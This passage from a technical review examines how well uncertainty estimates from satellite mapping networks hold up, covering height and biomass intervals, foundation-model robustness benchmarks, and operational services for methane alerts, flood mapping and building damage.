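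The wildfire task held out a year rather than a region. Its score was perfect, but on days with real fires the uncertainty was low whether the network was right or wrong, so a fire service could not have used the uncertainty estimates to spot the fires the network was about to miss.

Yadav and colleagues checked how often the true value fell between their network's 10th and 90th percentile estimates, which should happen 80% of the time. They report 82% for building height, 79% for canopy height and 82% for biomass. But they also counted values up to 1 m outside the interval, or 10 tonnes for biomass, and this tolerance can raise coverage substantially. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5 m, about the network's RMSE for canopy height, an interval that covers 80% of values with the tolerance covers only about 62% without it.

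Their other network, which predicts a mean and a standard deviation, had no such tolerance. For building height, 68% of errors lay within one standard deviation and 94% within two, almost exactly as expected for a normal distribution. For canopy height the shares were 82% and 94%, so the estimated uncertainty was too large for most pixels but slightly too small for those with the largest errors. Yadav and colleagues trained and tested in the same countries and left distribution shift to future work.

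Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke (2026), in *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression*, added uncertainty estimates to an existing height model by training only its last layers to predict 11 percentiles. This added less than 10% to the running time. When tested on about 49,000 heights measured by the GEDI laser instrument, the 90% intervals were 6.5 m wide on average and contained 88% of the heights.

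They also checked Lang and colleagues' 2023 global canopy-height map, which combines several networks that each give a standard deviation. Its 90% intervals were twice as wide, at 12.8 m, but contained only 64% of the heights. Yadav and colleagues had tested a global height product by Lang and colleagues against airborne laser data from Finland, and found 79% of its errors within one standard deviation and 94% within two. A product's uncertainty estimates can therefore appear too wide in one test and much too narrow in another. The two tests used different reference data as well as different areas, so location alone may not explain the difference.

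In *Overcoming 'Physics Shock' in Earth Observation*, Gebre, Talreja and colleagues (2026) estimated flood depth from radar images of 11 floods around the world and validated the estimates in areas geographically separate from the training areas. When they grouped pixels by the variance the network predicted, the actual squared error rose almost linearly, by 0.85 for each unit of variance.

That is a good result, but other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with it. In the sample with an uncertainty breakdown, the average variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 m. The RMSE on the validation data was 3.3 m, although the mean absolute error was only 0.26 m. The figures may cover different pixels, but a gap of that size suggests that the network made a few very large errors that its uncertainty estimates did not reflect.

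| Test | How well the uncertainty matched the errors | Tested in new regions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rey and colleagues | Found badly mapped images, but few of the wrong pixels | None reported |
| Kondylatos and colleagues | Loss fell in 4 to 9 of 9 steps, depending on the task | Only for volcanoes |
| Yadav and colleagues | 79% to 82% inside 80% intervals, with a tolerance | No |
| Schrödter and colleagues | 88% inside 90% intervals | None reported |
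| Gebre and colleagues | Squared error rose by 0.85 per unit of variance | Yes |

Within the area covered by the training data, a network's uncertainty estimates usually rank predictions sensibly by how likely they are to be wrong, and their coverage can come close to the stated level. Mapmakers most need the estimates in new regions, where there is the least evidence that they are reliable. It seems safer to treat them as guesses there until some local reference points confirm them.

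### Can anyone separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty?

Separating the two kinds would tell a mapping agency whether to label more examples or to look for another sensor.

Using an ensemble and the law of total variance, Gebre and colleagues attribute only 1.18% of the variance in their flood depths to the model. They infer that more training data for this terrain would probably help little, and that better results require optical images or a site visit. However, they did not check this split against a known answer, whereas Wang and colleagues did so for data uncertainty. The ensemble's members may also share the same errors.

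Several machine-learning studies suggest that uncertainty cannot be reliably split into data uncertainty and model uncertainty. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) compared several methods and found that the two estimates affect each other, although data uncertainty should not depend on the model. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested a wide range of methods and concluded that none separates the two in practice. For an ensemble trained on ordinary photographs, both estimates captured practically the same thing. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reached the same conclusion about two common methods. It also warns that strict regularisation, which keeps a network simple to prevent overfitting, can make model uncertainty show up as data uncertainty.

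Part of the problem is the usual entropy formula for class labels, in which total uncertainty is the sum of data uncertainty and model uncertainty. With two classes, the total cannot exceed 1 bit, so a pixel with 0.9 bits of data uncertainty can have at most 0.1 bits of model uncertainty, however few examples of that kind of landscape the networks were trained on.

The model's share of the total uncertainty also depends on the formula. For the two networks that gave forest probabilities of 90% and 10%, the share is 53% with the entropy formula. With variance, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers, it is 64% (0.16 of 0.25). That paper also cites evidence that existing estimates of model uncertainty become almost random when the data are ambiguous.

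*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) raises the further concern that model uncertainty can shrink as networks grow, even if the gaps in the training data remain. In satellite mapping, the estimated model uncertainty for West Africa could therefore fall when a larger network is used, without training on any more images of the region.

Other researchers think a network can separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty if it is designed to. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains each estimate in its own part of the network. It trains the data estimate on the ambiguity of the labels and the model estimate on prediction errors that better training could reduce. On five benchmarks, this greatly lowered the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions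 worse. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), which used text, model uncertainty was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, while data uncertainty was nearly the same for both.

These results are hard to apply to satellite images. For text, disagreement within the ensemble indicated errors, but in tests by Rey and colleagues it was a poor indicator of wrong pixels. The designs also need labels that record ambiguity, such as several votes per example, but most satellite datasets have one label per place. The city scenes with ten votes would be good data for trying them.

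*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) accepts that estimates of data uncertainty and model uncertainty both rise when an image is degraded, so neither measures only one kind of uncertainty. It tests whether each estimate follows its own outside signal more closely. For photographs of faces, these signals were disagreement among annotators for data uncertainty and distribution shift for model uncertainty. This is a more modest claim than full separation, and an experiment can refute it.

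Most Earth observation researchers who have tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty are sceptical. Wang and colleagues found that the two "can barely be disentangled" with either of their methods for trees. Rey and colleagues did not try because earlier work had shown it was difficult, and Gou and colleagues preferred total uncertainty for their climate variables. The sceptics have the stronger case, at least for the methods used on satellite data today.

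An agency can test directly whether more labels would help, without relying on the network's own uncertainty estimates. It can train the network three times, on a quarter, half and all of its labelled data, and check whether the error on an independent sample is still falling.

### Intervals that fail for the tallest trees

A network's 90% intervals can have the correct coverage overall but much lower coverage for an important subgroup. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 forest plots are up to 30 m tall and 50 are taller. If the intervals contain the true height for 880 of the shorter plots and 20 of the taller ones, overall coverage is 90%, but coverage for the taller plots, which hold much of the carbon, is only 40%.

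In tests on real data, the percentiles predicted by Schrödter and colleagues were within 5 points of their targets for trees below 25 m. Above 30 m, more than 30% of the measured heights exceeded the predicted 95th percentile, when only 5% should. The intervals of Yadav and colleagues widened for very high values but still missed many of them, beyond about 37 m for canopy height and 500 tonnes for biomass.

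Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is the average coverage over a whole test set. Conditional coverage is the coverage within a group, such as tall trees, steep slopes or one country. Calculating it for each group exposes failures that the average can hide, but the groups need to be chosen carefully.

When Schrödter and colleagues grouped the same predictions by predicted height instead of measured height, the percentiles were well calibrated in every group. Both results can be true. Suppose that 1,000 plots look identical to the satellite, although their heights range from 15 to 35 m. The best possible network must give all of them the same 90% interval, which leaves out the 50 shortest and the 50 tallest. The interval then covers 90% of the plots when they are grouped by prediction, but none of the 50 tallest.

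Poor coverage of tall trees may therefore reflect data uncertainty rather than a mistake by the network, since the image may not contain enough information to tell a 30 m forest from a 35 m one. Some of the shortfall may also come from errors in the laser data. Schrödter and colleagues found cropland where the laser data showed heights above 30 m, almost certainly in error, while the network confidently predicted less than 10 m. Such cropland is counted as tall trees, which makes the network's coverage look worse.

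The grouping that matters depends on the user. A forester who reads 25 m on the map and wants to know how far off it might be needs calibration by predicted height. A conservation agency looking for the last stands of very tall trees needs to know the coverage by true height, because it would otherwise miss many of them while the map showed low uncertainty.

The two cases also need different remedies. Some groups, such as forest borders, can be recognised on the map. There, the 80% intervals of Schrödter and colleagues contained 70% of the heights, compared with 78% elsewhere. A mapmaker could widen the intervals at borders, using reference points from borders only. This doesn't work for tall trees, because nobody knows beforehand which pixels contain them. Widening every interval would make the map less useful for all the other forests, so the better solution is a measurement that distinguishes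 tall trees, such as laser data. Until one is available, the mapmaker can at least publish the coverage for each class of measured height.

That table requires enough reference points in the rare classes. With 100 reference points, a coverage of 90% has a 95% interval of about ±6 percentage points, which is narrow enough to reveal a drop to 70%. If only 2% of a region's forest is taller than 30 m, a simple random sample would need about 5,000 points to include 100 in that forest. Stratifying the sample, as for the clearing map, reduces the number needed, provided some points go to forest that the map shows as shorter than 30 m.

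## Do foundation models close the gap?

Labelled reference points are scarcest where mapmakers most need them, but Sentinel-2 images nearly all land every few days. A foundation model is a large network that developers pretrain on unlabelled imagery like this and then adapt to many tasks, ideally with few labels.

There is good reason to expect broad pretraining to make maps more reliable in new places. A Ghanaian field in the dry season is an out-of-distribution input for a network trained from scratch on French farms. A foundation model may have been pretrained on thousands of images of Ghana from every season, so many fewer places and dates should be out of distribution for it. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) describes the promise as a single pretrained network that transfers across sensors, regions and tasks with little extra effort.

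### How developers pretrain and adapt them

Training on unlabelled images requires a task whose answers come from the data itself. In masked image modelling, the software hides parts of an image and the network learns to fill them in. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar embeddings to an image and its caption, or to two views of the same place, and different embeddings to unrelated pairs. Some developers also connect the network to a language model so that people can ask questions about an image. To adapt a pretrained network, a mapmaker can continue training all its weights on labelled examples (fine-tuning) or freeze the weights and train only a small classifier on the embeddings.

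Several models now come with the embeddings already computed. *OlmoEarth v1.3*, released in October 2026 by the non-profit institute Ai2, condenses a year of radar and optical images into 128 numbers for every 10-metre pixel on Earth. Google offers yearly embeddings from its AlphaEarth Foundations model in Earth Engine. ESA's *Tessera AI model offers accessible way to view Earth* (2026) describes a similar product made from Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data. TerraMind, from IBM and ESA, is instead a network that users adapt themselves.

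Ai2 compared its OlmoEarth embeddings with those of AlphaEarth and the second version of Tessera in 27 tests on six continents, and OlmoEarth scored highest in 20. Ai2 also reports that its embeddings generalised best to places where the classifier had no training data. This is the most direct recent evidence for the optimistic view, but it compares only foundation models, so it doesn't show that any of them beats an ordinary network trained on the same labels.

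### Familiar images, unfamiliar labels

Pretraining on images of Ghana can teach a network what Ghanaian fields look like, but not which of them are maize. Suppose an embedding represents each field by a single number, about 1 for French maize and 5 for French wheat. A classifier trained in France would put the boundary at 3. If Ghanaian maize is at 4 and Ghanaian cassava at 8, the classifier labels all the maize as wheat, even though the embedding separates the two Ghanaian crops.

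Twenty labelled fields from Ghana might be enough to move the boundary to 6, so a foundation model can be very useful to someone with a few local labels and still fail for someone with none.

### Tests that hold out whole regions

*Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation* (2026) directly compares four foundation models with a U-Net, a common type of convolutional network, on mapping farm fields in six regions. The U-Net is trained only on the labelled images. Training in each region and testing in each of the other five gives 30 transfers.

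In *Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation*, the U-Net scored highest overall. One of the two measures was the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random field pixel higher than a random pixel outside the fields. Ordinary supervised training had a particular advantage in transfers into or out of Kenya. Foundation models did better in some cases, and small classifiers on frozen features beat the U-Net within India. Frozen features also often matched full fine-tuning when the training and test data came from the same region. The paper concludes that the practical value of foundation models for this task is mainly their low cost.

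Other tests from 2026 also give reasons for caution:

- **Wildfires:** *When local gains fail to transfer* (2026), whose title gives the main result, used about 120,000 labelled pixels from six fires. It tested small classifiers on frozen embeddings from fires left out of training, in Greece and Spain.
- **Commuting:** *Do Satellites See Commuters?* (2026) applied models to the UK without any local census data. The ranking of the foundation models inverted on the new continent. AlphaEarth scored 0.515 and SatCLIP, which learned to match images with their locations, scored 0.513. RemoteCLIP, which learned from images with captions, reached only 0.388.

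*Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation* (2026) reports a more favourable result and uses a design that other studies could copy. For each of Africa, South Asia and South America, it trains one model on that region alone, one on everywhere else and one on all the data. Comparing the second model with the third shows how much accuracy is lost without local labels. A gain that appears only in the model trained on all the data would not help a country without field plots.

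Rankings among foundation models are also less certain than they look. In *geo-eval-harness*, Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) ran 100 models on 20 datasets under the same conditions. Among the ten best classification models, the 95% confidence intervals of two models on the same dataset overlapped 73% of the time. Two models can still differ when their intervals overlap. For example, scores of 80 ± 3 and 84.5 ± 3 overlap, but the difference of 4.5 is larger than its uncertainty of about 4.2. Still, many published "best" models probably owe their place partly to chance or to the test settings. Lehmann and colleagues also found that how much computation a model needs was only weakly related to how well it segmented images.

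The evidence so far suggests that pretraining reduces the labels and effort needed but does not reliably make up for a lack of labels in a region. A mapping team should therefore also train an ordinary U-Net and compare it with the foundation model in a held-out region before choosing.

### Blur, haze and noise

A model can also fail in a familiar place because the image is poor. *REOBench* measured this for 14 foundation models on six tasks, using 12 kinds of simulated disturbance at five strengths each. The disturbances included cloud, haze, blur, noise, missing strips of data, rotation and changes of scale. The three tasks that involve language left out rotation, shifts and changes of scale, because these can change the right answer. The table shows how many points the average score fell.

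| Task | Pretrained by filling in hidden parts | Pretrained on images with captions | Connected to a language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying scenes | 12 to 29 | 5 to 8 | 4 to 5 |
| Labelling each pixel | 9 to 10 | 5 to 8 | Not tested |
| Detecting objects | 5 to 8 | 5 to 6 | Not tested |
| Writing captions | Not tested | Not tested | 1 to 4 |
| Answering questions | Not tested | Not tested | 0 to 2 |
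| Locating a described object | Not tested | Not tested | 2 to 6 |

Motion blur reduced accuracy the most. The accuracy of RVSA, a model pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images, fell from 85% to 23%, and that of the best scene classifier, GeoRSCLIP, fell from 97% to 71%. RVSA probably lost more because a network trained to reconstruct pixels depends on fine detail, whereas one trained on captions, like GeoRSCLIP, learns the general content of a scene.

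The model that loses the least performance on disturbed images doesn't always produce the best map. On the segmentation task, Scale-MAE lost 9 points and GeoRSCLIP lost 5 to 8, but Scale-MAE's average IoU on disturbed images (60%) was still higher than GeoRSCLIP's on clean ones (57%). Scale-MAE is therefore the better of the two for mapping buildings.

Larger networks were more robust at classifying scenes but less robust at segmentation and detection, so increasing model size does not improve robustness on every task.

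These tests cover only one of the three senses of robustness, natural corruption, and only on high-resolution optical images, with no radar or Sentinel-2 data. They also include no ordinary network for comparison, so it is unclear whether pretraining helped. The three senses need separate tests. RemoteCLIP, for example, held up well under haze and noise but fell far behind AlphaEarth when the commuting task moved to the UK.

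### Uncertainty learned in advance

If a network can learn features once and reuse them everywhere, it may be able to do the same with uncertainty. Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*. They trained a classifier on a large dataset, froze it and added a small module that learned to predict how large the classifier's loss would be on each image. The module only had to rank the images by loss, so an image with a loss of 1.5 had to get a higher number than one with a loss of 0.2.

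They then ran the module on other datasets without further training. To check it, they found the image most similar to each test image according to the frozen features, and compared the two images' labels. A good module should be more uncertain when the labels differ.

Modules pretrained on satellite or aerial images passed this check on most measures, even in new countries and for new tasks. A module pretrained only on French aerial photographs gave the best results for tree species in Chile and New Zealand. Another, pretrained on European land cover, worked about as well on floating debris at sea as on land. Merging the 19 land-cover classes into five for pretraining did little harm.

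A module pretrained on ordinary photographs did worse than random guessing, although its underlying features were about as good as the others. The estimates were most reliable when the images used for pretraining and the images the module was applied to had similar pixel sizes, so a module pretrained on 10-metre imagery is a poor choice for 20-centimetre photographs.

Kondylatos and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on each new task and removed the images that the module rated most uncertain. The average loss on the remaining images generally fell, but on the French aerial photographs it fell only after they redefined an image's loss as the loss of its worst pixel. That result is weaker evidence because they chose the new measure after the original one had failed. The uncertainty estimates for parts of an image looked reasonable over snow and cloud but did not always match the pixels'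 losses.

The module outputs a ranking rather than a probability. A mapping agency could use it to decide which images to check first, but not to put an error range on a height, such as 20 ± 3 m. The frozen networks were also classifiers that the team had trained on labelled data, so it is not yet known whether the method works on models like OlmoEarth.

### Letting the model decline to answer

SHRUG-FM, which Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues presented in 2025 and extended in 2026, flags the images on which a foundation model is likely to fail so that a person can check them. It combines three kinds of signal:

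- **The place:** how extreme its terrain, water and land cover are compared with the pretraining data, and how many pretraining images came from nearby.
- **The embedding:** how far it lies from the 64 groups into which the software has sorted the pretraining embeddings.
- **The task:** how uncertain an ensemble is about the map, including how much its members disagree.

A small decision tree turns these signals into "accept" or "check", so an analyst can see, for example, that the software rejected an image because the ensemble members disagreed.

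Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues tested the 2026 version on burn scars in the United States and on floods and landslides worldwide. They counted an image as a failure if its F1 score was below 0.6, or below 0.5 for landslides. The table shows the share of failures among the images left after they removed the most doubtful ones. The "best single signal" is whichever individual signal did best in that column.

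| Task | All images kept | Half kept: SHRUG-FM | Half kept: best single signal | Three quarters kept: SHRUG-FM | Three quarters kept: best single signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burn scars | 33% | 9.0% | 13.7% | 22.3% | 20.3% |
| Floods | 21% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 14.9% | 13.9% |
| Landslides | 53% | 42.5% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 47.1% |

For burn scars, the gain is substantial if the agency can check half the images. Out of 100 images, 33 would fail, and only four or five of those would be among the 50 accepted. The analyst would catch the other 28 or so, but would also check about 22 images that were fine. If the agency can check only a quarter of the images, the combination is no better than the best single signal on any of the tasks.

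That comparison is a little harsh on SHRUG-FM, because nobody knows beforehand which single signal will be best. SHRUG-FM had the lowest failure rate on all three tasks when averaged over all possible shares of images kept. But disagreement within the ensemble was the best single signal in five of the table's six comparisons, so an agency could get most of the benefit from that alone. The landslide figures are very uncertain because the test set has only 68 images, and a single image changes the figure for keeping half of them by about 3 points.

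The signals about the place are the most relevant to new regions, but the evidence on them is mixed. For floods, the decision tree used the density of nearby pretraining images in all 30 training runs. For burn scars, leaving out the signals about the place raised the AUROC for detecting failures from 0.79 to 0.84. In a 2026 conference abstract, the team reports that failures cluster in particular climates and regions, which suggests where to collect more pretraining data. However, the tree learned from labelled examples of each task, and the test did not hold out whole countries. The foundation model was also small, with about 23 million parameters.

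### Adding the usual uncertainty methods

Developers could also attach standard uncertainty methods to a foundation model. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) tests four of them on SAM2, a general model for outlining objects in images. The test images show streets and rooms, so the results are only indirect evidence about satellite maps.

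The model was trained on clear street scenes and tested on versions with simulated rain and fog. Its average IoU fell from 77% to 47% in rain and 54% in fog. The table shows the calibration error and the share of misclassified pixels that the method marked as uncertain. A pixel counted as uncertain if its uncertainty was above the median for its image, so marking half the pixels at random would catch 50% of the errors.

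| Method | Calibration error: clear, rain, fog | Wrong pixels marked: clear, rain, fog | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network, no added method | 1.0, 5.1, 3.1 | 76%, 81%, 80% | 59 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 1.8, 0.8, 7.5 | 81%, 84%, 77% | 203 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.3, 5.3, 5.7 | 80%, 78%, 81% | 656 ms |
| Ensemble with a shared encoder | 0.7, 7.1, 4.8 | 92%, 83%, 89% | 315 ms |
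| Evidential network | 5.0, 12.2, 14.3 | 51%, 75%, 67% | 73 ms |

No method was best throughout. Test-time augmentation had the best calibration in rain and nearly the worst in fog. The ensemble was the best calibrated of the five on clear images but worse calibrated than the single network in rain and fog. It still flagged most of the wrong pixels, so it might be useful for sending doubtful areas to an analyst even where its probabilities are wrong. The evidential network did no better than chance at finding errors on clear images.

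The ensemble's trouble in bad weather may be a problem for foundation models generally. Its ten members shared one pretrained encoder, so they probably shared its errors in fog. Training ten separate foundation models would make the members more independent, but it would take far more compute than training ten small networks.

### Models that answer in words

Some models generate fluent answers to questions such as "How many ships are in the harbour?", whether or not the image supports those answers. An invented answer is harder to notice than a patch of wrong pixels, because the model produces no map to compare with the image.

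*REOBench* measured how much models' answers worsen when the image is degraded. Question-answering scores fell by less than 2 points for every model. These models therefore appear to be the most robust of all foundation models, but a model that ignores the image would also do well on this test. For example, a model that always answered "yes" to "Is there a ship?" would get the same score however hazy the image was.

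LHRS-Bot answered 35.72% of the questions correctly on clean images and the same percentage under seven of the nine disturbances, most likely because most of its answers did not depend on the image. The model classified scenes with 88% accuracy and lost 5 points under disturbance, so it can use images for some tasks.

A small drop is also weaker evidence of robustness when the model performs poorly to begin with. GeoChat located the described object in only 19% of cases on clean images and lost 2.2 points, which is 12% of its score. GeoGround lost 3.4 points from a score of 76%, or about 4.5% of its score.

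None of these figures measures how often a model invents answers or whether its confidence is justified. *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends checking for geographic hallucination and caption accuracy. As with the ship network, a developer could count how often the model reports a ship in an empty harbour. The developer could also ask for a probability with each answer and test calibration as for a classifier. Until a developer has published such results for a model, its answers are best used to find images worth looking at, not as a record of what the images contain.

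### How the overviews treat reliability

*Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* discusses reliability partly through benchmark results. It cites one benchmark in which foundation models did not consistently beat ordinary supervised networks, and another in which no model was best on every task. In a third, pretraining on several types of data could help when labels were few, but transfer to new places remained difficult. Otherwise, the paper mostly advises developers to hold out test data from the regions, periods or sensors that match the intended use, compare their model with strong and simple alternatives, and report calibration.

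*No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* identifies 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 and argues that their results are too hard to compare because the benchmarks differ in pixel size, class definitions, geographic coverage and label quality. Some benchmarks measure accuracy on small image patches, while others measure the quality of a finished map. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues write that earlier work on geospatial foundation models has barely considered uncertainty.

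In November 2026, Ai2 and Taylor Geospatial, which develops open geographic data, announced a partnership that includes common benchmarks, and asked people who use the models which tests they should contain. A test on a held-out region and a comparison with an ordinary U-Net would be good candidates, since the U-Net performed best in the field-mapping transfers.

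## What a service needs before it relies on a model

A team that has chosen its model by testing it on a held-out region still has to run it on new images every day, often for people who never see a test score. A dependable service needs four things:

- **Known error rates for each use.** A rescue coordinator needs to know what share of the damaged buildings the map misses. An analyst who checks alerts one by one also needs to know how many are false.
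- **Stability.** Those rates should hold from month to month, through new seasons, software versions and satellites.
- **Detection of bad inputs.** The service should flag images that cloud hides or that are unlike the training data.
- **Action on doubtful output.** Either a person checks it or a fixed rule withholds it.

Services that map methane leaks, floods and damaged buildings have published enough of their records to compare them with this list.

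### Methane alerts from the United Nations

The UN Environment Programme runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which looks for large leaks from oil and gas sites, coal mines and landfills and notifies the companies and governments responsible. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García et al., 2025) describes the first 11 months in which MARS used deep learning.

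Methane absorbs infrared light at known wavelengths. Software compares each pixel's spectrum with this absorption pattern and produces a map of apparent methane, on which roads, solar panels and dunes can look like gas. An ensemble of five U-Nets takes this map and the colour image as input, and the system averages their outputs. Analysts then check each alert against the wind direction, known facilities and earlier images of the site, and delete the false ones.

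Růžička and colleagues do not state a minimum share of leaks that the system must find. The safeguard is human review. At least two analysts verified every plume in the archive that the training data came from, and a third had to confirm any plume that MARS reported to a company or government.

Tests of an ensemble of networks that detects methane plumes show why a service should test on whole scenes. On small tiles, about half of which contained a plume, 80% of the pixels that the ensemble marked as plume were correct. On 200 whole scenes, each about 75 km wide, it found 207 of 311 plumes and raised 1,501 false alarms, so only 12% of its alerts were real. The two percentages differ partly because one counts pixels and the other counts alerts, but the main cause is that whole scenes are mostly cities, rivers and mountains, which were rare in training. The ensemble still raised far fewer false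 alarms than a single network, which averaged 3,565, or a simple threshold on the methane map, which produced 79,273.

The table compares the tests on whole scenes with the record in service for three instruments. The networks learned only from data from EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station, and MARS then applied them to data from the EnMAP and PRISMA satellites.

| Instrument | Plumes found in tests | Plumes found in service | Alerts that were real in tests | Alerts that were real in service |
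| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMIT | 207 of 311 (67%) | 1,990 of 2,697 (74%) | 12% | 14% |
| EnMAP | 102 of 137 (74%) | 659 of 907 (73%) | 7% | 4% |
| PRISMA | 113 of 143 (79%) | 202 of 323 (63%) | 4% | 8% |

For EMIT and EnMAP, the tests were quite good at predicting the share of plumes found. For PRISMA, they overestimated it by more than chance would explain.

The true share of plumes found is probably lower than the table shows, because the analysts can count a missed plume only if they find it themselves. They had also not yet reviewed 112,778 alerts, more than three quarters of the total. If only 1% of those were real, they would add more than 1,100 plumes to the 2,851 the analysts had confirmed. Růžička and colleagues also publish monthly counts, but these rise and fall with the number of images loaded, so they are little help in judging whether accuracy is stable.

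The average also hides differences between sources. The system found 79% of the known plumes from oil and gas, 81% from waste and 63% from coal. Růžička and colleagues point out that coal mines are often in mountains, where plumes have different shapes, and that coal is underrepresented in the training data. The terrain seems the more important reason, because waste is also underrepresented but has the highest rate. The missed plumes also tended to be smaller.

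Giving the networks the latitude and longitude of each image slightly improved the test scores, but the team left this information out of the deployed system because the networks might memorise old leak sites and do worse in new areas. The central African biomass model, which did as well with coordinates as with satellite data, suggests that this was a sensible precaution.

### Copernicus flood maps

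The Global Flood Monitoring service, part of the European Union's Copernicus emergency service, has the clearest published requirements of the three. Its original algorithms use thresholds, fuzzy logic and Bayesian statistics rather than deep learning, but a service built on neural networks could set and check targets in the same way. The flood service automatically processes Sentinel-1 radar images of land. Wagner, Bauer-Marschallinger and colleagues (2025), in *The fully-automatic Sentinel-1 Global Flood Monitoring service*, report that it typically delivers a map within five hours of the image.

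EODC's *GFM quality assessment* lists targets of at least 99% for availability, 95% for timeliness and 70% for accuracy. An availability of 99% allows about three and a half days of outage a year. Accuracy here means the critical success index, another name for the IoU of the flooded class. The flood in the first section's table scored 67%, which would just miss the accuracy target.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the results for 2025 in July 2026. It tested 12 floods, and ten met the target with scores of 73% to 89%. The other two, coastal Ecuador and central Ireland, scored 63% and 67%. The map of normal water did worse and failed in three of the 12 cases. It scored 31% in northern Togo, 39% in northern Thailand and 53% in eastern India. The service uses that map to tell a flood from a lake or river, so if the map shows a seasonal lake as dry land, the lake's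 yearly return can look like a flood.

The assessors selected the 12 cases, so the results are not an estimate of global accuracy. Wagner and colleagues found good accuracy for large floods and in temperate and tropical regions, and lower accuracy for small floods and in dry regions.

The score also covers only floods that the satellite imaged. *EuroFlood* (2026), which indexes flood-depth maps derived from this service, notes that Sentinel-1 can miss water in cities, under vegetation, and in floods that come and go between two passes. Two satellites operated from 2017 to 2021, when one failed, and it was not replaced until 2025. Each satellite repeats its track every 12 days. If a flood lasts three days in a place that only one track covers, the chance of an image is 25% with one satellite and 50% with two. The service could therefore have missed many more short floods in 2023 than in 2020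 while its accuracy score stayed the same. To know whether a service is stable, an operator needs to track both its accuracy and the chance that it images a flood.

The service has a built-in way to indicate uncertainty. Three independently developed algorithms map the water, and a majority vote decides each pixel (*Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits*, 2026). If each algorithm were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 97% of the time. The actual gain is probably smaller because all three use the same radar image. For example, dry sand reflects about as little of the signal back to the satellite as calm water does, which may explain some of the service's difficulty in dry regions.

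A separate likelihood layer shows users when the algorithms disagree. *Estimating ensemble likelihoods for the Sentinel-1 based Global Flood Monitoring product* (2023) tests this layer on a flood in Myanmar and on difficult terrain in Somalia. Another layer masks areas where the radar cannot map floods reliably. Nobody checks individual maps before release, so on the day of release users have only these two layers to judge a map by. The operators assess quality every three months.

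### Building damage after disasters

Models that map disaster damage almost always face a distribution shift, because each disaster hits a new place. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft platform that avoids much of this problem by training a small network on the new image alone, after an analyst outlines a few damaged and intact buildings on it. One round of labelling, training and review takes an hour or two. The platform and its predecessors have supported 31 disaster responses since 2023.

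The benchmark results say little about this method. Robinson and colleagues tested a second method, which trains a simple classifier on embeddings of each building, and reached an AUROC of 0.84 with 1% of the labels and 0.92 with half of them. They have not yet run a matching test of the per-image networks, which did the work in the recent responses that they describe in detail. For those, the evidence comes from checks made during the response:

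| Place | Damaged buildings found | Marked buildings that were damaged | Reference data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rolling Fork, United States, 2023 | 80% | 86% | Field data |
| Black River, Jamaica, 2025 | 96% | 82% | Interpreted images |
| Montego Bay, Jamaica, 2025 | 86% | 71% | Interpreted images |
| St. Elizabeth, Jamaica, 2025 | 76% | 91% | Interpreted images |
| Toamasina, Madagascar, February 2026 | 97% | 79% | Interpreted images |
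| Toamasina, Madagascar, March 2026 | 83% | 87% | Interpreted images |

The last column matters most. Neither the network nor a person interpreting the image from above can see a collapsed interior under an intact roof, so both may call the building intact, which raises the score. An outside team compared the lab's map of the 2023 earthquake in Turkey with ground truth for health facilities. The map identified only 43% of the damaged facilities, though it correctly marked 94% of the undamaged ones. Counting damage over a wider area around each facility raised the share of damaged facilities identified to 71%, partly because the software had not counted rubble outside a building's outline as damage to that building. Health facilities in one earthquake are not typical of every disaster, but it seems wise to treat the high scores from interpreted images as an upper limit.

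The platform marks buildings under cloud as unknown, which applied to 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings in Black River. The lab estimated that 31,000 buildings there were damaged, with a 95% interval of 26,000 to 37,000, and put this at 62% of those large enough to assess. That implies about 50,000 buildings were large enough to assess, but only 45,000 were free of cloud, so the estimate seems to include some buildings under cloud. It would be too low or too high if the hurricane hit the cloud-covered area harder or less hard than the rest of the town, and the interval does not account for that error.

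Robinson and colleagues set no minimum accuracy and describe the maps as aids for setting priorities, not a replacement for field checks. Copernicus is more cautious, and *Examples from the Copernicus Emergency Management Service* (Salamon, 2026) presents AI for building damage as something the service is still investigating. The same slides report that outlining burnt areas takes a human interpreter 2 to 3 minutes and takes 7 to 12 seconds with AI, but they don't compare accuracy.

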